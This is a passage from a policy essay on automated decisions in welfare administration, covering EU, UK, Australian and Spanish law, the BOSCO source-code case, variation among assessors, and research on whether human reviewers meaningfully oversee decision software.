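The Act will also not cover some of the software in this field. Its definition of AI is not meant to include programs that only carry out rules people wrote, so a points calculator would be excluded even if nobody could override it. A formula whose weights come from a statistical analysis is a borderline case. Programs that only rank eligible people may also fall outside the listed use, depending on how courts read "evaluate", even though being ranked last has much the same effect as a refusal for someone who needs supportive housing this winter.

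### Australia's disclosure rule

Australia has no equivalent of Article 22, but from 10 December 2026 federal agencies and many companies must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026), the rule applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The privacy regulator's examples include eligibility for housing assistance.

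The rule applies whether or not the program is AI. Even a spreadsheet with formulas can count, so an agency can't avoid the rule by calling its software a simple calculator. The policy must describe the kinds of information the agency uses, the kinds of decisions that programs make alone, and the kinds that programs substantially and directly inform. An agency that fails to comply can face civil penalties.

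The aged-care department may find it awkward to choose between the two descriptions. A delegate signs every home-care level, which suggests that the program only informs the decision. But the delegate cannot choose a different level, which suggests that the program alone makes the decision. The department would have to disclose the program either way.

Joan gains little from this. She can read that software uses information about her health to set levels of care, but she does not get an explanation of her own level or a new right to have someone reconsider it. The agency can also leave out commercially sensitive details, though it cannot withhold details merely because they would attract criticism. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the federal government plans to regulate automated decisions more generally, in work led by the Attorney-General. Such a framework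 would help applicants most by giving them a right to a review by someone with the power to change the result.

These laws apply unevenly across the three arrangements below. The entries are interpretations of the legal texts, and courts could disagree with several.

| Arrangement | EU Article 22 | EU AI Act | UK Act | Australian rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An official signs a points total that she cannot change | Probably automated | Probably outside | Probably automated | Covered |
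| Staff almost always follow a statistical score | Probably automated | High-risk | Depends on how they review it | Covered |
| Staff often reject a statistical score | Probably not automated | High-risk | Probably not automated | Covered if the score directly informs decisions |

An agency could dispute the first row by arguing that an assessor's judgment goes into the points. It is unsettled whether gathering the facts counts as involvement in the decision, but an assessor who cannot respond to the result seems to provide evidence rather than make the decision.

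### Spain's fight over the BOSCO code

About 1.7 million Spanish households received a discount on their electricity bills in early 2026, according to La Nueva España's *El descuento de la luz para consumidores vulnerables* (2026). All existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018, and government software called BOSCO then checked whether they qualified, according to the free-software organization FSFE (2026). Electricity companies use BOSCO to check new applicants.

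In 2018 Civio, a non-profit that investigates public bodies, asked the ministry for BOSCO's specification, test results and source code. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council granted access to everything except the code. Later that year, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio reported significant errors that had kept eligible people from getting the discount. An outsider could evidently find some faults without seeing the code.

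Two lower courts agreed with the government that the code should stay secret. They accepted that the state can hold intellectual property in its own software and relied heavily on a report by the official whose unit ran BOSCO. He warned that an attacker who studied the code might find an unknown weakness and reach personal data, including records of disability and domestic violence. This is a real danger with a badly built program, but a unit that has to defend its own software is not the best judge of how great it is. Civio also avoided much of the danger with its fallback request at the final hearing, which was for at least the lines that make the decision, so that it could check them against the legal criteria.

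The state's lawyer also argued that the program was only a tool, since each case still ended in an administrative decision that a court could review for lawfulness. This is correct but incomplete. A widow who is refused can't easily tell whether the program has misread the law, and if she assumes that it hasn't, she will not go to court.

The Supreme Court overturned the earlier judgments on 11 September 2025 and ordered access to the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*, 2025). According to Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025), the court rejected national security and intellectual property as automatic grounds for secrecy. Civio won the case and has an interest in reading it broadly. The court's own summary describes a weighing of interests, so the government might still be able to withhold code if releasing it would do concrete harm, for example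 by showing people how to avoid a fraud check.

At the end of 2025, Civio was still waiting for the code and planned to have the judgment enforced in 2026. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Civio was preparing requests for other programs, including some in social security and the public employment services. If the ministry delivers the code, outsiders will be able to check BOSCO fairly completely, because it applies fixed rules. They would learn much less from the code of a statistical model, since they would also need data to find out how often it was wrong.

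### Where responsibility goes missing

An accountability gap exists when nobody has to explain a wrong result, correct it and answer for it. The gap is most visible when the person who signs a decision can't change it, like the Australian delegate who has no power over the home-care level in her own letter. She can't reasonably answer for the formula, and the people who wrote it did not decide Joan's case. Article 22 and the UK Act would cover this arrangement, because a signature alone is hardly involvement, but both allow a law to authorize automated decisions. Australia's disclosure rule would make the agency publish the program's role without giving the delegate more authority. Courts are also of limited help, because a judge can't fault her for not using a power the rules deny her.

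Blame can fall on the worker who entered the data. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used the term *moral crumple zone* for someone who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense. Australian officials came close to making assessors into one when they emphasized that good results depended on assessors' skill in completing the form. Sometimes the worker is at fault. A fair inquiry would test this by correcting her entries and running the calculation again to see whether the result was reasonable.

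Under the GDPR, the organization in charge of the data is responsible for its accuracy and must be able to demonstrate it, so a European agency could not tell an applicant to take up an error with the assessor instead. But the GDPR does not determine whom the agency disciplines or which contractor it penalizes. Under the AI Act, agencies might even blame the employee who oversees a system for every error she misses, though the Act's requirement that she have training and authority would at least give her a defense.

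When a contractor stands between the agency and the applicant, the person who hears a complaint may not be the one who can act on it. In Spain the household deals with an electricity company, while the ministry owns the program. The SCHUFA ruling addressed this kind of split, and it can oblige the organization that produces a decisive score to explain it. In Australia the agency that arranges for the program's use generally has the duty to disclose, so it has to get the necessary facts from its supplier. Compensation is harder to obtain. The GDPR lets people claim damages for breaches of data protection law, but a formula can leave someone with too little care without breaching that law. When Indiana's contract with IBM failed, the courts awarded damages to the state but none to the people the state had refused.

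A review does little good if it only applies the same formula again, as critics feared would happen with Australia's disability budgets. Suppose 100 people whose support is too low ask for a review. In 40 cases someone recorded a wrong answer, and in 60 the formula gives too little weight to a correct one. The review fixes the 40 and confirms the 60, so the agency can report that most of its decisions were right. European and British law give people the right to contest an automated decision and have a human intervene, but neither clearly allows the reviewer to depart from a formula set by law. The UK Act explicitly requires meaningful human involvement in a reconsideration only under an exception for law enforcement. Ministers could extend this requirement to benefits by regulation.

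People cannot effectively challenge some rules because nobody outside the agency can reproduce them, as in Idaho before a lawsuit forced the state to disclose its formula. The CJEU's 2025 ruling would give one applicant an explanation of her own result, which is usually too little to rebuild the whole calculation. The BOSCO judgment gave a watchdog the whole program, but it relied on Spanish transparency law, which does not bind other countries. An Australian privacy policy does not need much technical detail. To close this gap, an agency would have to publish its rules and weights, along with some invented applications and their correct results, so that an expert could check her reconstruction of the calculation.

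Other errors show up only when many cases are compared. Dutch parents could see that the tax authority was investigating them, but not that its model treated nationality as a sign of risk across thousands of files. Individual explanations are a poor way to expose such errors, because each one can be accurate and still reveal nothing about how other people were treated. Regulators can examine the whole system, as the Dutch data protection authority eventually did. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. The assessment will still depend on the honesty of whoever does it, and an applicant who suspects a pattern can't order one.

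### Liability and the number of people who appeal

Agencies can reply that using software does not remove their liability. The Australian Human Rights Commission likewise states that responsibility stays with the public institutions that design and implement such systems. Courts have enforced this principle. Judges stopped the formulas in Idaho and Arkansas, and Michigan settled for $20 million. On this view, people who see an accountability gap confuse who made a mistake with who is liable for it, and the agency is always liable.

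Appeals also correct errors. In the year to June 2025, about 5,200 appeals in Australia's disability scheme changed the decision, and the agency will have learned something about its own mistakes from some of them.

But the scheme has more than 700,000 participants, so there was only about one appeal for every hundred participants. If we assume, for illustration, that 5 percent of participants had a budget that was clearly wrong, the successful appeals would have helped about one in seven of those people. The comparison is rough because not everyone gets a new decision each year, and the agency's internal reviews correct some errors before they reach the tribunal. Requests for review are similarly rare in aged care.

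A low appeal rate does not prove that people are accepting wrong decisions without appealing. To find out whether they are, an agency could reexamine a random sample of unchallenged decisions and compare the errors in it with those found in appeals. If the sample contained few mistakes, the agency could defend its decisions much better with that result than with its appeal figures.

Even a perfect appeals system cannot help people who never receive a decision. Research by the Spanish institute EsadeEcPol, reported by La Nueva España, found that only about a quarter of the households eligible for the electricity discount in 2022 were getting it. The share was 46 percent for large families but only 9 percent for pensioners on the minimum pension. Many of the households without it had probably never applied.

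Holding an agency to account in court also takes years. Civio needed seven years to win the BOSCO case, and the ACLU needed four to get a ruling on Idaho's formula. A successful appeal could help more people, and sooner, if the agency searched its records for everyone the same faulty rule had affected. Sorting software makes this easier than with paper files, because a program can recalculate years of old cases once someone has corrected the rule. None of the laws described here clearly requires an agency to do that for people who did not complain.

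## Should uniform rules or professional judgement have the last word?

The law can require a human to take part in a decision, but it rarely says how far they may depart from the standard result. Supporters of uniform rules want people with the same needs to get the same support, whoever assesses them, while supporters of professional judgement want someone to be able to act when the standard result is wrong for a particular person.

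### The same case, different results

When English care managers rated the same written cases, they disagreed widely about how much help each person needed. For one case, 15 percent chose "low", 42 percent "moderate", 27 percent "substantial" and 5 percent "critical", according to Community Care's *Social workers ‘more generous’ to clients in high-threshold councils* (2012). Each council set a band below which it usually paid for no care, so the same applicant could get care or be turned away depending on who assessed her.

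A written case leaves out much of what an assessor learns on a visit, so real decisions are better evidence. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) examined more than 2 million applications for US disability benefits from 2005 and 2006. In most offices a computer program gave each new file to the next available examiner, so examiners should have received similar mixes of cases. They approved 36 percent on average, and their approval rates had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In testimony to Congress, reported by ThinkAdvisor (2012), Maestas put the standard deviation at about 6 points after adjusting for factors such as age and type of illness. An examiner one standard deviation above the average would therefore approve about 42 of 100 typical applicants, and an examiner one standard deviation below it would approve about 30. Part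 of this gap is due to chance, because examiners with 250 cases each would typically be about 3 points off the average even if they all judged alike.

Maestas and colleagues also estimated that for 23 percent of applicants, the choice of examiner determined whether they ever received benefits. But Garcia-Gomez, Koning and colleagues (2023) point out in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards* that this figure compares the strictest examiner with the most lenient, and few applicants would meet either. Removing the differences between examiners would change the result for about a tenth as many applicants, which is still tens of thousands of people.

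Appeals correct some of this, but they favor people who persist. About 35 percent of the applicants whom examiners refused did not appeal. Of those who did, three quarters eventually won benefits, on appeal or through a new application. Cases that reached a judge took an average of 811 days in total. The people who gave up seem to have had milder impairments, so many might have lost anyway. Strict examiners probably do the most harm to the ones who would have won.

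Shared guidelines do not prevent such differences. *Outcome Variation in the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* notes that approval rates vary widely between states, even though all 50 use the same guidelines. States also differ in how ill their applicants are, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between examiners. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026), an analysis of US asylum decisions, avoids comparing courts for the same reason. It also excludes applications filed after people learned who their judge was, since some may have applied only because of that judge.

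Discretion can hide prejudice too. Garcia-Gomez and colleagues cite research by Low and Pistaferri, who found that the US program wrongly rejected women substantially more often than men, apparently because examiners overestimated women's chances of finding work relative to those of men with the same health and experience. A formula can contain the same prejudice, as critics of the Austrian employment model argued, but it is easier to see in a published weight than in an examiner's assumptions, which show up only in statistics.

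Discretion rewards articulate applicants, but this gives only limited support to uniform rules. A scored questionnaire also depends on what people say about themselves, so an applicant who describes her pain well will do better under either system.

In a large program, differences between individual assessors have little effect on the total budget because they mostly cancel out. If 400 assessors each spend about 10 percent too much or too little, in no particular direction, the total will typically be off by only about half a percent. The budget is at risk when most assessors become more generous together. This may have happened in England, where care managers in councils with stricter thresholds seemed to rate the same needs higher. Programs can also control costs by means other than tighter assessment. In the early 1990s, about 12 percent of the insured population in the Netherlands received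 disability benefits, and Garcia-Gomez and colleagues credit much of the later fall to rules that made employers pay for long sickness absences and try to prevent them.

### What a fixed rule leaves out

A form with 20 yes-or-no questions has more than a million possible sets of answers. Its designers can weigh each question and test the common combinations, but no trial will include every combination that matters. Arthritis, poor eyesight and a steep staircase may each add a point to an applicant's total, yet together they could make it dangerous to go to the bathroom at night. A designer who thinks of this combination can add a rule for it, but an assessor who visits the home can see the danger without one.

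Software may also lack the facts that prompted the decision. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a child-protection model in a large county in the western United States that uses a family's past records but not the new report of abuse or neglect. Its score therefore addresses a somewhat different question from the legal one. A family with no history might score low even if the caller had just described a serious injury.

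Mistakes in a rule affect more people than mistakes by one official. In the American disability study, an examiner decided about 125 initial claims a year. If she misunderstood an illness that affects one applicant in a hundred, she would mishandle roughly one case a year, and that person might meet someone better informed on appeal. A national formula with the same flaw would mishandle about 11,000 a year. Supporters of rules can reply that one correction would fix the formula, while nobody might ever notice the examiner's mistake. That reply is good only if someone looks for errors in the formula and has the power to correct them.

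Many people also believe that an applicant is owed a hearing, even if a program would be right more often. If the state refuses Joan help with washing, she should be able to explain why she needs it to someone who can change the decision. A meeting with an official who can only repeat the calculation isn't enough, which is one reason to support the Australian Ombudsman's call for a power to change home-care results. Not every applicant needs a long interview, however, since most of those who get what they asked for have nothing to dispute.

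### A Dutch formula that assessors can correct

Dutch disability insurance combines a strict formula with a narrow kind of discretion. It pays people whose health has reduced what they can earn, according to their degree of disability:

degree of disability = (1 − earnings capacity / former earnings) × 100

An applicant needs at least 35 to get anything, and payments rise at 45, 55, 65 and 80. To estimate her earnings capacity, a doctor first records her limitations. An occupational assessor enters these, along with her education and basic skills, into a program that searches a database for jobs she could do. The program cannot consider her mental capacity or social skills, so the assessor reviews the list and may rule out jobs that are not feasible. Three feasible jobs determine the result. If the assessor cannot find three, the applicant counts as fully disabled.

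Suppose two applicants could each still earn €500 a week. One used to earn €750, so her degree of disability is 33% and she gets nothing. The other used to earn €1,000, so his is 50% and he gets €350 a week. If the assessor rules out one job and each can then earn only €480, her degree of disability rises to 36% and she gets €210 a week. His rises to 52%, which is in the same band, so his payment stays the same.

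Garcia-Gomez and colleagues analyzed applications from 2006 to mid-2017 and found that assessors ruled out jobs more often for people who had earned low wages. Among applicants who ended up just above the first threshold, assessors had ruled out at least one job for 46.2 percent of the low-wage group and 32.5 percent of the high-wage group. Without these exclusions, 25 percent of that low-wage group would have received nothing, compared with less than 5 percent of the high-wage group.

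Some assessors were probably helping people whom the formula treats harshly, perhaps without realizing it. They may instead have been responding to mental health problems that the program could not consider, but this is less likely because low-wage applicants were less likely to have a psychiatric diagnosis, and the pattern remained among people with similar diagnoses, education and limitations. Under the formula, a low earner has to be more severely impaired than a high earner to qualify, because she has less income to lose. This follows from the idea of insuring earnings. If legislators accept that consequence, assessors have been quietly softening their policy. Otherwise, legislators should change the formula for everyone.

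The help also depended on which assessor an applicant happened to get. About a quarter of assessors were more lenient than average with one wage group and stricter than average with the other. In a simulation that randomly gave applicants a different assessor, about 7 percent of low-wage people with partial benefits would have lost them. High-wage applicants the agency had refused would have had a 13 percent chance of a partial benefit, while refused low-wage applicants would have had almost no chance.

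Even so, this is a better compromise than a binding total or a free choice of award, because the assessor has to dispute a particular job, which another person can check, and cannot simply decide that someone deserves more money.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Letting people correct software helps only if they do it well. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that they usually do. Of the 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents he examined, 20 restricted decisions that software makes alone, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

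Green argues that research does not support the hopes behind these policies. People are bad at recognizing which of a program's results are wrong, so they often replace correct ones. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. He also points out that agencies adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions themselves.

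His other criticism is that a human reviewer can make a bad tool look safe. Austria's employment service praised its model's precision and objectivity, but answered critics by calling it only a second opinion. The caseworker can also become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when software that managers chose fails.

Green therefore wants the agency to justify using the tool at all before anyone discusses who will supervise it. In his view, whether its use is justified depends on how far testing has shown that the tool can be trusted and how much discretion the decision needs.

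| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy tool | Software decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with software only where research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy tool | People decide, with software only where research shows a benefit | People decide without software |

An agency might therefore automate the income calculation for a cash benefit but leave Joan's level of care to a person. If it wanted staff to use a tool, it would first have to test whether they made better decisions with it. It would then have to publish its case for using the tool and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

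Some later field evidence is more encouraging than the research Green reviewed. *Better Together* (2025), on Grimon and Mills's randomized trial in child protection, reports that the algorithm made workers less likely to investigate Black children, particularly those at low risk. The workers prevented some of the extra scrutiny of Hispanic children that the algorithm would have caused. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, the trial also found fewer hospital-reported injuries. People and software can evidently correct each other in some settings. This weakens the case for Green's general pessimism but not for his proposal, since an agency could use results like these to justify its tool.

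A bigger weakness is that the proposal requires proof mainly from agencies that want to change something. An office where one examiner approves 42 percent of similar applicants and another approves 30 percent has never had to justify that arrangement. Green says rejecting a tool need not mean keeping the old system, but an agency should measure its current decisions as carefully as it tests the software.

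People seem to think a process is fairer when they are told that an official decides. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 online participants about a system for finding illegal holiday rentals, based on one in Amsterdam. Some read that software decided whether to send the owner a warning, and others that software flagged the property and a civil servant decided. The second group rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale, apparently because they thought the decision-maker was more capable and had more integrity. They also rated the decision-maker as more benevolent, though their average rating was still slightly negative.

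The experiment did not compare different kinds of official or include a process without software. Someone who wants home care may also feel differently from someone the city suspects of breaking a rule. Two earlier studies found no clear difference between automated decisions and those with a human involved. Yurrita and colleagues think this may be because the person in those studies only supervised the software, while the person in their experiment made the decision.

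Participants thought more highly of the process when its description included a civil servant, even though they learned nothing about whether the civil servant made better decisions. This gives some support to Green's fear that a human reviewer can create unwarranted trust in a tool.

### Making human review more useful

Green thinks one of the more promising measures is to have staff record a preliminary decision before they see the software's result, and he cites experiments in which this improved decisions. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* suggests another reason to do so. In its simulated welfare office, as the software became more accurate on routine cases, the language models acting as reviewers relied on it more in unusual ones, but only if they saw its advice first. If people behave the same way, improving the software could make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.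 However, the Swiss employment experiment showed that recording a first opinion does not fix bad incentives.

A similar precaution would help the Dutch program. Its assessors can try out different jobs and see how each choice changes the benefit. The agency could hide the benefit until the assessors have finished judging the jobs, so that its size would not influence them. Some low earners would lose help as a result, which is a reason to reconsider the formula at the same time.

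Some agencies require written reasons for overrides, but Green lists this requirement among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. The reasons can show the agency what its form is missing, even if they do not improve the individual decision.

A second assessor can catch mistakes that the first one missed. Haim and Vaithianathan note that child-protection agencies moved toward team decisions after research found that teams tend to predict risk better. If two assessors working separately each notice 60 percent of wrong results, together they will notice 84 percent. They will probably notice fewer if the second sees the first one's conclusion. Using a second assessor doubles the work, so an agency might reserve it for refusals and results close to a threshold.

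Double assessment of a random sample is much cheaper. An agency that makes 10,000 decisions a year could reassess 400 of them with 4 percent more visits. These reassessments would protect few applicants directly, but they would show how often assessors disagree and about what. Haim and Vaithianathan cite work by Ho and Sherman suggesting that peer review, training and monitoring tend to work better than correcting decisions afterwards.

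Running a tool in parallel, before its results count, shows how often it would change a decision, but not how staff will react once they see the results. To learn that, the agency needs a comparison of decisions made with and without the scores, like the one Haim and Vaithianathan found by accident. The computer system in the county they studied could display the risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, teams with access to the score accepted fewer low-risk reports for investigation. The effect was modest and weakened after the early months, so a short pilot would have overstated it. An agency could show its scores at a random half of meetings and repeat the comparison a year later.

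Publishing the rules lets outsiders check a calculation and challenge specific parts. A Dutch applicant who knows which three jobs the agency chose can work out her own result and explain why she can't do one of them. Checking is harder where every office has its own method. American states used at least 124 instruments to assess people for long-term care in 2016, according to Revaluing Care's *Discretion or Standardization*, so an adviser who has mastered one may have to learn another in the next state. Publication may encourage coaching, but staff who use a form every day learn its thresholds anyway, so secrecy mostly disadvantages applicants without experienced help.

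Allowing only officials to refuse applications protects applicants from software errors but not from officials' errors. Human examiners made the refusals in the American disability study, yet most people who contested them eventually won. Some had new evidence or had become sicker, so not every reversal means that the examiner was wrong. Even so, the reversal rate is too high to treat a human decision as sufficient protection, and it would be sensible to add a second review of refusals.

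### What an agency should measure

Suppose staff in two offices each change 2 percent of the software's results. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Measure | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Results that staff raised | 1% | 0.2% |
| Results that staff lowered | 1% | 1.8% |
| Two assessors without the software chose the same level | 85% | 85% |
| A separate assessor agreed with the office's final level | 84% | 66% |
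| Appeals that changed the result | 20% | 60% |
| People on the lowest level who needed emergency care within six months | 4% | 9% |

In office A, the final results agree with an independent assessor about as often as two assessors agree with each other, so staff may change little because there is little to correct. In office B, staff leave in place many results that an independent assessor would change, and the changes they do make mostly reduce support. The override rate is the same in both offices, so neither conclusion can be drawn from it.

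Green describes European and British guidance under which a decision may count as automated if staff agree with the software too often. He objects that an agency should improve or stop using a tool that needs many corrections. A target for disagreement would also encourage staff to change correct results.

With 400 independent duplicate assessments, the agreement rates in the table would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish the two offices. The agency should also work out how much agreement to expect by chance. If 90 percent of applicants qualify, two assessors who approved people at random at that rate would agree 82 percent of the time. Assessors can also agree and still be wrong, for example if their training led them all to underestimate dementia.

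The appeal figures support the same conclusion, but office B might have a good legal advice center nearby that takes only strong cases. Its higher rate of emergencies could also have an innocent explanation, such as an older population, so the agency should compare people of similar age and health.

Following up applicants whom the agency ranked low is worthwhile even when the results are hard to interpret. In the American study, about half of the applicants who were finally refused disability benefits earned more than $1,000 a year afterwards. The others may have been unable to work, unable to find a job or able to live on someone else's income. An agency that refuses people because it believes they can work should find out which of these explanations applies.
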